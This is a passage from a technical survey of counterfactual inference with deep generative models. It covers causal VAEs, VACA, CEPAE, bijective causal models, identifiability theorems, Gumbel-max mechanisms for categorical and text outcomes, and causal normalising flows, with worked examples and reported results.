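If the parents stay the same, the formula returns the original image exactly, even if the networks are untrained. A perfect reconstruction therefore does not show that z has captured the true noise.

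### Digits and brain scans

Pawlowski and colleagues first tested the framework on Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with adjustable stroke thickness. They made thickness t a cause of brightness i:

i = 191 · s(0.5 ε + 2t − 5) + 64

Here s is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and ε is standard normal noise. With ε = 0, increasing the thickness from 2.5 to 4.5 raises the brightness from about 160 to 252. Because the experimenters defined the true model, they could compute the correct counterfactual image for each digit.

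The table compares three models. In the independent model, the image depends on neither thickness nor brightness. In the conditional model, the image depends on both, but thickness does not affect brightness. The full model has the correct graph. For each model, the table shows how well it fits the data (higher is better) and its average error per pixel, on a scale up to 255, when the query raises the thickness by 2.

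| Model | Lower bound on log-likelihood | Counterfactual error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | −5,925 | 41.6 |
| Conditional | −5,527 | 31.8 |
| Full | −5,693 | 17.6 |

The conditional model fits the data better than the full model, but its counterfactual error is almost twice as large, so choosing by likelihood would have led to the wrong model here. In its counterfactuals, the strokes get thicker but not brighter.

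The second experiment used 13,750 brain scans from UK Biobank, a British health study, reduced to slices of 64 × 64 pixels. In the assumed graph, age and sex affect brain volume, and age and brain volume affect the volume of the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities. Increasing a person's age in the model slightly enlarged the ventricles and shrank the brain, but kept the person's individual pattern of folds. These changes are plausible, but there were no true counterfactuals to compare them with. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest approximating a counterfactual with a second scan of the same person some years later. They stress that any conclusion depends on the assumed model being correct.

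### Why a good encoder can recover the wrong noise

Two autoencoders can fit the data equally well and still give different counterfactuals. For example, let the parent pa be 0 or 1, and let z be standard normal. One decoder computes x = pa + z. The other computes x = z when pa = 0 and x = 1 − z when pa = 1. Because z is symmetric around zero, both decoders produce the same distribution of x for each value of pa, and a simple encoder can invert either of them exactly.

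For a unit with parent 0 and x = 2, both encoders return z = 2. If the parent had been 1, x would have been 3 under the first model and −1 under the second. Changing the parent back to 0 returns x to 2 in both models, so testing whether an edit is reversible would not distinguish them either.

*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) concludes that, in general, abduction returns whatever noise variables a model is defined with. For a VAE, these are the latent code and the residual, which it calls "properties of the model rather than of the images". Pawlowski and colleagues had also acknowledged that counterfactuals may not have a unique answer when mechanisms are flexible.

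Restricting the mechanism can remove some of this ambiguity. Requiring the noise to be added to a function of the parents rules out the second decoder, which adds z under one parent value and subtracts it under the other. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) uses additive noise in the latent space, where the causal variables are learned codes. Abduction encodes the image and subtracts from each code the value predicted from its parents, giving ε_i = z_i − f_i(pa_i). The method then changes one code, recomputes its descendants with the same ε and decodes the result. The subtraction is exact, but the resulting ε still depend on which codes the encoder has learned.

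### Deeper latent codes for sharper images

Pawlowski and colleagues' decoder had very little noise of its own, which makes a VAE behave much like a normalising flow. De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, see this as a partial explanation for the poor quality of its random samples. They replace the single code with a hierarchy z_1, …, z_L, in which each code's distribution depends on the codes above it. The decoder builds up the image from the top layer down:

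h_i = h_(i+1) + f_i(z_i, pa)

Here h_i is the decoder's internal state at layer i, and the network f_i adds the contributions of that layer's code and the parents. The last state, h_1, determines the mean and standard deviation of every pixel, and the residual works as before. This hierarchy is expressive enough to produce sharp images of 192 × 192 pixels.

In one version, the distribution of the codes does not depend on the parents, so the codes are part of the image's exogenous noise. This version has a weakness, shown by the example with two decoders: many different codes can explain the same data. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues therefore also built a version where the parents influence the codes, which makes the codes mediators between the parents and the image. They cite a theorem that such a dependence can make a VAE's codes identifiable up to changes such as reordering.

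This mediator version can separate direct from indirect effects. Let g(pa, z) be the generated image, and let z′ be the codes the image would have had under new parents pa′. The direct effect, g(pa′, z) − g(pa, z), changes only the parents. The indirect effect, g(pa, z′) − g(pa, z), changes only the codes. With digits, the direct effect preserved the writer's style, and the indirect effect altered it.

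To compute z′, the method infers the noise of each code and reuses it in a mixture of the distribution of codes under the new parents, with weight π, and the encoder's distribution for the original image, with weight 1 − π. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that the mixture helped preserve an image's identity. But π affects only counterfactuals, so it can't be chosen by how well the model fits the observed images.

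On an extended Morpho-MNIST task, the two hierarchical versions performed similarly. After an intervention on the digit, a classifier recognised the intended digit in 99.5% of images from the hierarchical model without mediators, compared with 83.2% from the 2020 model. The brightness error after an intervention on thickness was also lower for the hierarchical model (1.78, compared with 8.31), but the thickness error was slightly higher (0.125, compared with 0.112).

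### When the image does not respond to the intervention

A decoder can produce correct random samples for each parent value and still leave an image almost unchanged when only the parent changes. This happens when the abducted codes contain information about the parent. For example, if the code of a chest x-ray contains information about the patient's sex, the decoder can use the code and ignore the label.

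De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues correct this with a second round of training. They first train the causal model as usual, together with predictors that estimate each parent from an image. They then repeatedly draw a new value pa′_k for parent k from its distribution in the data, generate the counterfactual image x′, and adjust the image mechanism to minimise

−log q(pa′_k | x′)

where q is the predictor's probability for the new value. The loss is small when the predictor recognises the intervention in the image. To prevent this from damaging the original model, the average lower bound on the log-likelihood of the real images must not fall below its level before fine-tuning. A penalty whose weight adapts during training enforces this constraint.

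Fine-tuning made a large difference on medical images. The table gives the score for each variable when the intervention is on that same variable. AUC measures how well the predictor separates two groups, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Images | Variable | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | Sex (AUC) | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Brain scans | Ventricle volume (error in ml) | 3.94 | 1.83 |
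| Chest x-rays | Race (AUC) | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Chest x-rays | Disease (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.98 |

These scores come from the predictors that the fine-tuning optimises against, so they probably overstate the improvement. An image can score well because of small features unrelated to how the anatomy would have differed. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe their evaluation as pragmatic and do not claim that their counterfactuals are identifiable.

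### VACA: one autoencoder for the whole graph

The models so far train a separate mechanism for each variable, so errors in one variable can grow as they pass to its descendants. *VACA* (Sanchez-Martin, Rateike and Valera, 2021) trains a single autoencoder for all variables. Each observed variable X_i has a latent variable Z_i, which should capture whatever the parents of X_i do not explain.

VACA represents the causal graph as an adjacency matrix A, in which A_ij is 1 if X_j is a parent of X_i or if i = j, and 0 otherwise. The encoder and decoder are graph neural networks, in which each node updates its state using messages from its neighbours. A defines the neighbours, so messages travel only along causal arrows.

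To intervene on X_i, VACA sets the matrix entries for the arrows into X_i to zero. It then encodes the chosen value to get a new Z_i and runs the decoder with the altered matrix. For an interventional query, VACA samples the other latent variables from their prior distribution. For a counterfactual query, it gets them by encoding the observed data point with the original matrix.

The decoder needs enough hidden layers that cutting an arrow removes the influence passing through it. In a graph where X_1 affects X_3 both directly and through X_2, a decoder without a hidden layer lets Z_1 reach X_3 only along the direct arrow. That arrow must then also carry the indirect influence, so cutting the arrow from X_1 to X_2 would not remove that influence. With one hidden layer, Z_1 can also reach X_3 through the hidden state of X_2, and the cut blocks that route.

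If the longest directed path in the graph has γ arrows, the decoder needs at least γ − 1 hidden layers. The encoder must have no hidden layers, so that Z_i depends only on X_i and its parents. In the three-variable graph, a decoder without hidden layers meets the paper's condition for observational data but not its condition for interventions.

Sanchez-Martin and colleagues call these design conditions necessary, but they are not sufficient. Suppose X_1 = Z_1, X_2 = X_1 + Z_2 and X_3 = X_2 + Z_3. A decoder with a hidden layer can still compute X_3 as Z_1 + Z_2 + Z_3 through direct arrows alone. This fits the data perfectly, but after an intervention on X_2, X_3 would still vary with X_1 when it should not.

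In tests on synthetic data, VACA usually matched interventional distributions better than its competitors. On a loan model with seven variables, its distance from the true interventional distribution was 6.9, compared with 27.4 for CAREFL, a normalising flow that uses only the causal order, and 213.7 for separately trained autoencoders. The counterfactual results were more mixed. On a model of census data with eleven variables, the squared error was 5.3 for VACA and 1.2 for CAREFL, whose abduction is exact.

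### Fairness in credit decisions

Sanchez-Martin and colleagues also used VACA to audit classifiers that predict credit risk from a German dataset. A classifier is counterfactually fair if its prediction for a person would have been the same had their sex been different. The measure of unfairness is the change in the probability of a prediction when VACA changes the person's sex, in percentage points:

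| Inputs to the classifier | Unfairness |
|---|---|
| All variables | 14.0 |
| All variables except sex | 13.3 |
| Only variables that sex does not affect | 0.1 |
| VACA's latent variables, without the one for sex | 0.5 |

Leaving out sex barely improves fairness, because sex also affects other variables, such as savings. Using only variables that sex does not affect is fair but reduces accuracy. According to the paper, the classifier that uses latent variables is about as accurate as the one that uses everything.

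The low unfairness of the latent-variable classifier is less informative than it looks, because VACA also generates the counterfactuals for the audit. When VACA changes a person's sex, it keeps their other latent variables fixed, and these are the classifier's only inputs. The audit would therefore miss any traces of sex in those variables. Sanchez-Martin and colleagues state that the latent variables need not correspond to the true noise.

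### An entropy penalty for time series

When a drug's patent expires, cheaper generic versions typically reduce its sales by 60–70% within the first years. A company may want to know what its sales would have been without the generics. A forecast from earlier sales cannot account for later shocks, such as bad weather that disrupts deliveries of all drugs. *CEPAE* (Garriga, Sanz and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder to infer these shocks from the sales observed after the patent expires.

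The encoder receives the earlier sales H, the event E and the later sales Y, and outputs a code Z. The decoder reconstructs Y from Z, H and E. Replacing E with "no event" while keeping Z gives the counterfactual. As with the medical images, this fails if Z already contains the effect of the event. Garriga and colleagues therefore penalise the entropy S(Z), which measures how much information the code can carry. With C = (H, E), they show that

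S(Z) = I(Y; Z, C) + S(Z | C, Y) + I(Z; C) + S(C | Y) − S(C)

I denotes mutual information, which is zero for independent variables. The last two terms depend only on the data. Good reconstruction keeps the first term high, so the penalty should mainly reduce the second term (the irrelevant variation in Z) and the third (the overlap between Z and C).

Entropy is hard to estimate, so the actual loss uses the standard deviation σ_i of each code dimension within a batch:

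average squared reconstruction error + λ Σ_i σ_i

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty does not guarantee that Z is independent of the event. For example, the encoder could divide every code by 1,000 and the decoder could multiply it back, which would make the penalty tiny without removing any information.

However, the penalty was essential in the experiments. In one synthetic dataset, the event lowers a series by 0.7, and every series has an unrelated shock at a random time. In a confounded variant, the earlier trend influences whether the event occurs. A third dataset adds a simulated sales promotion to real shop data. The table shows the mean absolute error of the counterfactuals, first for adding an event that did not happen and then for removing one that did.

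| Method | Synthetic | Confounded | Shop sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from earlier data | 0.199 / 0.198 | 0.199 / 0.201 | 0.101 / 0.080 |
| Conditional VAE | 0.144 / 0.137 | 0.145 / 0.187 | 0.105 / 0.083 |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 0.087 / 0.083 | training failed | 0.065 / 0.061 |
| CEPAE | 0.066 / 0.068 | 0.088 / 0.086 | 0.056 / 0.056 |

On the shop data, the ordinary VAE was no better than a forecast, and CEPAE without the entropy penalty had an error of 0.256, the highest of any method.

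Garriga and colleagues also applied the method to private sales data, using 2,310 series with an event and 3,000 without. The true counterfactuals are unknown, so they added artificial bumps to the observed sales and measured how much of each bump appeared in the affected months of the counterfactual, ideally 100%. CEPAE did best but still reproduced only 56% when adding an event and 79% when removing one, compared with 31% and 71% for the VAE.

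The paper cites a 2023 result by Nasr-Esfahany and Kiciman that the true mechanism is not identifiable in general when the noise has several dimensions. Garriga and colleagues therefore treat Z only as a useful proxy for the noise and argue that a small counterfactual error may be good enough in practice.

Companies with comparable series that the event did not affect can instead use synthetic control, which predicts the missing sales from those series. Garriga and colleagues simulated such series by adding random noise to the true counterfactual. Synthetic control was slightly more accurate than CEPAE when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, but less accurate at 0.2 and above.

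## Bijective causal models: when a counterfactual has one answer

Two autoencoders can fit the same data perfectly and still give different counterfactuals, because each recovers only the noise of its own model. In *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023) consider only mechanisms whose noise can be recovered exactly, and work out what further assumptions are needed for all models that fit the data to give the same counterfactuals.

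### Recovering the noise exactly

Let X be the parents of an outcome Y, and U its noise. The mechanism Y = f(X, U) is bijective if, for each fixed x, every possible outcome comes from exactly one value of U. Abduction is then a simple calculation, u = f⁻¹(x, y). Several common models have this form:

- additive noise, Y = g(X) + U
- location-scale noise, Y = l(X) + s(X) · U, where s is always positive
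- post-nonlinear models, Y = h(g(X) + U), where h is invertible.

A learned mechanism can give the correct counterfactual without recovering U. Suppose the true mechanism is Y = 2X + U and a network learns Y = 2X + W/10. For a unit with X = 1 and Y = 3, abduction gives U = 1 in the true model and W = 10 in the network. Setting X to 0 then gives Y = 1 in both.

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that two bijective mechanisms give the same counterfactuals if and only if a single invertible function, the same for every x, converts the noise of one into the noise of the other. The noise a network learns can therefore be any invertible transformation of the true noise, provided the transformation does not change with x.

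### The sign-flip example

Bijectivity alone does not rule out such a change. Let U be standard normal and independent of X, which is 0 or 1, and compare

Y = 2X + U and Y = 2X + s(X) · U, with s(1) = 1 and s(0) = −1

Both mechanisms are bijective and, as with the two autoencoders, they produce identical data and experimental results because U is symmetric. For a unit with X = 1 and Y = 3, both give U = 1. If X had been 0, Y would have been 1 in the first model and −1 in the second.

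The first of the paper's three theorems covers the Markovian case with a single outcome variable. If U is independent of X, and f is either strictly increasing in U for every x or strictly decreasing in U for every x, the data determine all counterfactuals about Y. This monotonicity condition rules out the sign-flip model, which increases in U when X = 1 and decreases when X = 0. Lu and colleagues had proved a similar theorem in 2020.

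The proof matches quantiles. Let F(x, y) be the share of units with X = x whose outcome is at most y. If f increases in U, a unit's rank by outcome among the units with X = x is also its rank by noise. Because U is independent of X, the unit has the same noise rank in the whole population. It would therefore have the same outcome rank under any other value x′, and its counterfactual outcome is

y′ = F⁻¹(x′, F(x, y))

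where F⁻¹(x′, q) is the outcome at rank q among units with X = x′. If f decreases in U, the ranks reverse twice and the result is the same. The formula contains only observable quantities, so every monotone model that fits the data must agree with it.

In the example, outcomes under X = 1 are normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so Y = 3 is at the 84th percentile. The 84th percentile under X = 0 is 1. The sign-flip model instead moves this unit to the 16th percentile, which is −1.

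Monotonicity is a strong assumption about people, and a randomised trial cannot test it. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, it requires that any two who would do equally well without a drug also do equally well with it, and that a patient who would do better than another without the drug never does worse than them with it.

The sign-flip example also shows that advice in the survey by Poinsot and colleagues needs a further condition on the mechanisms, such as monotonicity. They write that, without hidden confounders, knowing a causal ordering and connecting all the variables accordingly is "sufficient to compute counterfactuals". An ordering is enough to carry out the three steps of the computation and, in the Markovian case, to identify every interventional query, but it does not identify the counterfactuals. Both models in the example have the ordering X, Y and no hidden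 confounder, yet they give different answers for the same unit.

### Instruments and back-door variables

The quantile argument fails if a hidden confounder makes U depend on X, because a unit's noise rank among units with the same X is no longer its rank in the population. The other two theorems handle this case by using an additional observed variable.

One theorem uses an instrument I, and both I and X take finitely many values. The mechanism must again be monotone in a fixed direction, and every combination of noise and X must be possible. The instrument must also be strong enough that the determinant of the matrix of probabilities P(X = x | U = u, I = i) stays away from zero for every u.

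When X and I are binary, the determinant is, up to its sign,

P(X = 1 | u, I = 1) − P(X = 1 | u, I = 0)

If the instrument is a reminder to take a drug, it must therefore change the chance of taking the drug at every level of the noise. The condition would fail if patients in the worst health ignored reminders, even if reminders worked well on average. In the earlier clinic example, where the outcome was yes/no, a reminder only narrowed the range of possible effects, but it can determine each patient's counterfactual when the outcome is continuous and the mechanism is monotone.

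The last theorem uses a recorded variable Z that accounts for all the dependence between X and U, as in back-door adjustment. It allows the noise and the outcome to have several dimensions, and it requires Z to influence the noise strongly enough instead of requiring monotonicity.

The sign-flip example shows why such a Z helps. Suppose U is normal with mean Z instead of 0, and the true mechanism is Y = 2X + U. Among units with X = 0 and Z = 1, the average outcome is 1. The sign-flip model predicts −1, so it no longer fits the data. Flipping the noise left its distribution unchanged only because that distribution was symmetric around zero for every unit. The theorem assumes that the mechanism varies smoothly with X, so it does not strictly cover a binary X, but it relies on the same idea that a relabelling of the noise that depends on X would have to preserve the noise distribution for several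 values of Z at once.

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues train their models by generating the noise in a way that guarantees the required independence. In the Markovian case, they draw the noise independently of X and train an increasing network to match P(y | x). With an instrument I, one network produces X from I and the noise, and a second produces Y from X and the same noise. With a back-door variable Z, one network produces the noise from Z, and a second produces Y from X and that noise. They use normalising flows throughout, although these do not meet all the smoothness conditions in the theorems.

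### Ellipses and video streams

In the first experiment, a model must draw a whole ellipse from a single point. The noise U consists of the two numbers that determine the ellipse's shape, X is an angle, and Y is the point at that angle. A recorded variable Z influences both the shape and the angle. To draw the ellipse, the model predicts where the point would have been at every other angle. The back-door method had an average error of 1%. Two ordinary conditional generators, one of which also received Z as input, did not produce ellipses.

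Next, the experimenters shuffled the angles at random, which made X independent of U. This removed the confounding and made interventional questions easier, but a single network trained on the shuffled data had an average counterfactual error of 607%. When the noise is two-dimensional, its independence from X does not determine the counterfactuals, and the network no longer had any information from Z about how to align the noise across angles.

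The second experiment concerns video streaming, where a service divides each video into chunks of a few seconds and chooses a bitrate X for each. The throughput Y is the download speed achieved, and the hidden noise U is the capacity of the slowest link in the network. More capacity means more throughput at any bitrate, so monotonicity is plausible. Engineers want to know what throughput the same session would have had at other bitrates so they can test new algorithms on old recordings.

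The recordings came from a simulator, so the true counterfactuals were known. The table gives the squared error as a percentage of the error of a standard simulation, which assumes that bitrate does not affect throughput. CausalSim is an earlier method that uses adversarial training.

| How the bitrates were chosen | Method | Error (%) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Markovian | 4.1 ± 2.1 | 28 |
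| By one of ten algorithms, assigned at random | Instrument | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 127 |
| By one of ten algorithms, assigned at random | CausalSim | 9.3 ± 1.0 | 1,091 |
| From the recorded buffer level | Back-door | 10.4 ± 7.8 | 37 |
| From the buffer level, by one of two algorithms assigned at random | Instrument and back-door | 6.4 ± 2.4 | 49 |

All the methods removed about 90% or more of the standard simulation's error. Only the instrument method and CausalSim used the same kind of data. Their accuracy was similar, but the instrument method trained almost nine times faster. The Markovian method had the lowest average error, but a company would have to stream to its customers at random bitrates to collect the data it needs. The back-door method needs no experiment, but its results varied widely across the ten training runs.

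### Noise with several dimensions

A companion paper, *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023), explains why the shuffled ellipses caused trouble. It considers noise made up of two independent standard normal variables, whose samples form a round cloud in the plane. Rotating the cloud around its centre leaves its distribution unchanged. One can therefore turn any mechanism into a second mechanism that rotates the noise for some values of the parents and not for others. Both fit the data equally well, but they generally give different counterfactuals.

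For example, suppose Y = (U₁, U₂) for every value of X, and the rival rotates the noise by 90 degrees when X = 1. A unit observed at (2, 0) under X = 0 would be at (2, 0) under X = 1 in the original model, but at (0, 2) in the rival. The construction is general because a network can transform Gaussian noise into almost any other distribution. It applies to GANs, autoencoders and flows, even with unlimited data, a known graph and no hidden confounders.

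Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman also propose a check on learned models, for cases where nobody has proved identifiability. They train one model as usual, then train a second of the same kind to fit the data equally well while making its counterfactuals differ as much as possible from those of the first. If the counterfactuals cannot differ without worsening the second model's fit, they appear to be identifiable. Otherwise, the size of the difference is an estimate of how wrong the first model's counterfactuals could be. NeuralID compares two models in a similar way, but for one query at a time.

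In practice, the disagreement could grow without limit and dominate training, so the second model had a target level of disagreement, and training was repeated for several targets. One test used the relation between stroke thickness and brightness in the Morpho-MNIST digits, which satisfies the conditions of the monotone theorem. The second model's fit worsened as soon as the target required any disagreement.

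The other test used two-dimensional noise and a randomly generated bijective mechanism. The fit remained good until the average squared disagreement reached about 1. The experimenters had scaled the mechanism so that changing the parent moved the outcome by about the same amount. The learned counterfactuals could therefore, in the worst case, be as inaccurate as assuming the intervention changes nothing.

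The check has the same weakness as NeuralID: training may fail to find the model whose answer differs most. It also assumes that the network has the right form. If the true mechanism is the sign-flip model but both networks can only increase in the noise, they will give the same wrong answer.

### When two models are equivalent

Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, extend the theory from one mechanism to a whole SCM. Two SCMs with the same causal ordering are exogenously isomorphic if a one-to-one function h_i for each variable translates the noise of the first model into the noise of the second. These functions must turn the first noise distribution into the second, and the mechanisms must satisfy

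f_i⁽²⁾(v, h_i(u_i)) = f_i⁽¹⁾(v, u_i)

for all parent values v and almost every u_i. Chen and Du prove that isomorphic models agree on every counterfactual probability, including those that combine several hypothetical interventions. This result does not require the mechanisms to be bijective.

For bijective mechanisms, a "counterfactual transport" is the function that maps a unit's outcome under one set of parent values to its outcome under another. In the sign-flip example, the transport from X = 1 to X = 0 is y → y − 2 in the first model and y → 2 − y in the second. The causal ordering, the observational distribution (with a positive density) and all the transports together determine every counterfactual. The data do not determine the transports, so an analyst needs an assumption to identify them.

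The proposed assumption, triangular monotonicity, extends the monotone theorem to variables with several components. The first component of a variable depends only on the first component of its noise, the second on the first two, and so on. Each component must also be strictly monotone in its own noise, in a fixed direction. For Markovian models of this kind, the ordering and the observational distribution determine the entire counterfactual layer. The transport then matches the first component by its quantiles, the second by its quantiles given the first, and so on.

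This excludes the rotations, but the answers now depend on the order of the components. Suppose that Y has two standard normal components that are independent under X = 0 and have a correlation of 0.6 under X = 1. For a unit observed at (1, 0) under X = 0, matching the first component first gives a counterfactual of (1, 0.6), while matching the second first gives (0.8, 0). There may be a reason to order components such as a patient's blood pressure and weight, but the pixels of an image have no natural order. Optimal transport extends monotonicity to many dimensions in another way, without ordering the components.

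Chen and Du tested the assumptions on 50 randomly generated systems with three to eight variables each. For a flow defined by a differential equation, the average counterfactual error was 0.46 when the network satisfied all the assumptions. It rose to 0.53 when the noise terms could depend on each other, 0.67 when the network was not triangular and 0.79 when the causal ordering was reversed. All the systems satisfied the assumptions, so the test shows how much the error grows when a model drops a correct assumption, but not how much it grows when a model makes a wrong one.

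### Mechanisms that change direction

In some physical systems, the direction of an effect can change. For example, a small disturbance may push a robot's hand towards a door handle in one position and away from it in another. Tan, Chen and Du (2026) try to cover such systems with non-monotone triangular models in *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*. Each mechanism must still be bijective in the noise for fixed parents, but it may be increasing for some parent values and decreasing for others.

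In place of monotonicity, they require that, for any other model with the same ordering and observational distribution, the function converting one model's noise into the other's does not depend on the parents. They prove that, for bijective triangular models with the same observational distribution, this condition is equivalent to exogenous isomorphism, so the models agree on all counterfactuals.

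The proof is sound, but the condition comes close to assuming its conclusion. An analyst can't verify it by looking at one mechanism, because it concerns every model that fits the data. The paper's own example of a change in direction, Y = sgn(X) · U with normal noise, fails the condition, since Y = U fits the same data and gives different counterfactuals. Taken literally, the condition excludes even Y = 2X + U, because a model that flips the sign of U when X is negative also fits the data. The condition becomes useful only if outside knowledge limits which alternative models have to be considered. If an engineer knows at which positions the direction reverses, the quantile argument works again, with the 84th percentile matched to the 16th at those positions.

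Tan and colleagues built a network called CausalInverter with a switch that sets the direction of each mechanism based on its parents. On synthetic systems whose direction changed abruptly, its squared counterfactual error was 0.16, compared with 0.73 for a monotone model, and the switch was correct 98% of the time. When the noise is symmetric, observational data contain no information about the direction, so the network's built-in biases or other information, not the identifiability theorem, must explain success in such cases.

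CausalInverter was also tested on two simulated robot tasks. In the door task, it had to predict whether a door would have opened under a different action. Over three training runs, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 71% for a conditional flow and 55% for a Transformer. The flow predicted the door's angle more accurately, with a squared error of 0.05 compared with CausalInverter's 0.11, but more often put the door on the wrong side of the threshold for success. In a pushing task where the direction rarely changed, CausalInverter predicted success correctly in 56% of cases, compared with 75% for a simple linear model.

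### Outcomes with a few categories

These theorems help little when the outcome is a category, such as whether a patient survives. A bijective mechanism for a yes/no outcome has just two noise values, so it can only leave the probability of "yes" at p or swap it to 1 − p, as in the flipping coin model. Such a mechanism cannot represent a drug that raises survival from 40% to 70%. A realistic mechanism needs many noise values for each category, so abduction gives a distribution over those values.

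For a binary treatment and outcome, a weaker form of monotonicity still gives a single answer. It requires that the drug never kills anybody who would have survived without it. Suppose a randomised trial finds survival rates of 40% without the drug and 70% with it. Then 30% of all patients survive only because of the drug, and the chance that a treated survivor would have died without it is 0.3/0.7, or 43%. Without monotonicity, the trial is compatible with any probability from 43% to 86%.

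Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, looked for a similar condition for more than two categories. In their example, an outcome has four categories, with these probabilities under two actions:

| Action | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

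One way to generate the outcome is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of these lengths and draw a uniform random number. Suppose the outcome was category 2. If the pieces are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the random number was between 0.25 and 0.5, and under the alternative action it would have given category 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the same number would have given category 4, and we can't tell from any data which order is right.

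A change from category 2 to category 3 seems odd, because the alternative action makes category 3 less likely and leaves the probability of category 2 unchanged. Counterfactual stability rules it out. An outcome can change from i to j only if the alternative action multiplies the probability of j by more than that of i. Here the factors for categories 1 to 4 are 0, 1, 0.83 and 2.5, so an outcome in category 2 can only stay there or change to category 4. Oberst and Sontag prove that for two categories, stability implies monotonicity.

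The Gumbel-max mechanism, which Pawlowski and colleagues later adopted, satisfies this stability condition. It adds noise to each category's log-probability and picks the category with the highest total. With the same noise, another category can overtake the winner only if its log-probability rises relative to the winner's. In the example, the mechanism keeps category 2 with probability 10/13 and changes it to category 4 with probability 3/13.

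However, stability does not determine this answer. The table compares four mechanisms that produce the same data and experimental results. The last mechanism changes the outcome only as often as the difference between the two sets of probabilities requires.

| Mechanism | Stays in category 2 | Changes to 3 | Changes to 4 | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0% | 100% | 0% | No |
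| Intervals in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | Yes |
| Gumbel-max | 77% | 0% | 23% | Yes |
| Fewest possible changes | 100% | 0% | 0% | Yes |

The chance of category 4 is 100%, 23% and 0% under the three stable mechanisms, so the choice of Gumbel noise is a convention. Gumbel noise is convenient because it works with any set of probabilities and is easy to sample from, but neither the data nor the stability condition is a reason to prefer it to the others.

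How much this matters depends on the use. Oberst and Sontag wanted to help doctors review treatment policies learned by a computer. Their method takes recorded patient histories, generates what might have happened under the learned policy and picks out the cases with the largest differences. In a simulation of sepsis care, the method revealed dangerous assumptions in a learned policy that standard evaluation had rated too highly. A convention is acceptable for choosing which records a doctor should read, but it would be a poor basis for deciding in court whether a treatment caused a particular death.

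### Counterfactual text

Language models also choose among categories, since they produce text by repeatedly sampling the next word (or part of a word) from a probability distribution. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses the Gumbel-max mechanism to work out what a given text would have been if a modified model had written it.

For each word of the observed text, the algorithm samples Gumbel noise that gives that word the highest total of model score plus noise. It first draws this highest total, then draws a total for every other word from a Gumbel distribution truncated at that value. Subtracting the model's scores from these totals gives the noise. The modified model then generates a new text with the same noise at each position, using fresh noise only for positions beyond the end of the original text.

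Each noise value is tied to a position in the text, so the tenth word of the new text reuses the noise from the tenth word of the old one, even if the sentences no longer have anything in common. A program that draws words by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 has the same output probabilities as one that uses Gumbel noise, but it produces different counterfactual texts. Here, at least, an engineer can look up which rule the software uses.

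## Causal normalising flows

If a mechanism takes a single noise value as input, its output always increases with that value, and there is no hidden confounder, then the data determine every counterfactual about the output. Normalising flows suit such mechanisms because each layer of the most common type of flow is an increasing function with an exact inverse. A causal normalising flow models all the variables of a system this way in a single network.

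### How a flow assigns probabilities

A normalising flow turns noise u from a simple distribution, usually a standard normal, into data x with a smooth, invertible function. Let T be the inverse function, which turns data back into noise. For a single variable, the change-of-variables formula gives the density of the data:

p(x) = p_u(T(x)) · |T′(x)|

The first factor is the density of the noise value that produces x. The second corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the line near that value. For example, if x = e^u, then T(x) = log x and T′(x) = 1/x. The noise value that produces x = 2 is log 2, or about 0.69, where the standard normal density is 0.314. Near this point the flow stretches short intervals to twice their length, so the same probability covers twice the distance, and p(2) = 0.314/2 = 0.157.

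With several variables, the determinant of the Jacobian takes the place of T′(x). The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of each noise value with respect to each data value. Training simply maximises the average log-density of the data, without a discriminator or an approximate bound. However, the determinant of a large matrix is expensive to compute. Autoregressive flows avoid the expense by putting the variables in an order and computing each noise value from one variable and its predecessors:

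u_i = T_i(x_i; x_1, …, x_(i−1)), with T_i increasing in x_i

The Jacobian then has only zeros above its diagonal, so its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. Solving the equation for x_i gives x_i = f_i(x_1, …, x_(i−1), u_i). If every cause comes before its effects in the order, these equations have the form of an SCM with independent noise. In another order, the flow may fit the data just as well, but its equations are not the causal mechanisms.

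### Affine flows and the direction of cause

Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Autoregressive Flows*, built a causal model called CAREFL on this correspondence. Ordinary flows reorder the variables between layers so that all of them interact, but CAREFL keeps one order throughout. It also restricts every mechanism to an affine form:

x_i = t_i(x_1, …, x_(i−1)) + exp(s_i(x_1, …, x_(i−1))) · u_i

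Neural networks compute t_i and s_i, so the causes can change both the average and the spread of x_i. But the factor multiplying the noise is always positive, which excludes the sign-flip model.

The restriction makes it possible to learn the direction of cause from data. A fully flexible flow cannot do this, because it can model any two variables in either direction with noise that is independent of the assumed cause. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that, for two variables in an affine model with Gaussian noise, only one direction fits the data if t is a nonlinear, invertible function of the cause. The theorem needs nonlinearity because a linear model with Gaussian noise fits equally well in both directions. For example, if Y = X + U, where X and U are independent standard normal variables, then X = Y/2 + W, where W is normal with variance 1/2 and independent of Y.

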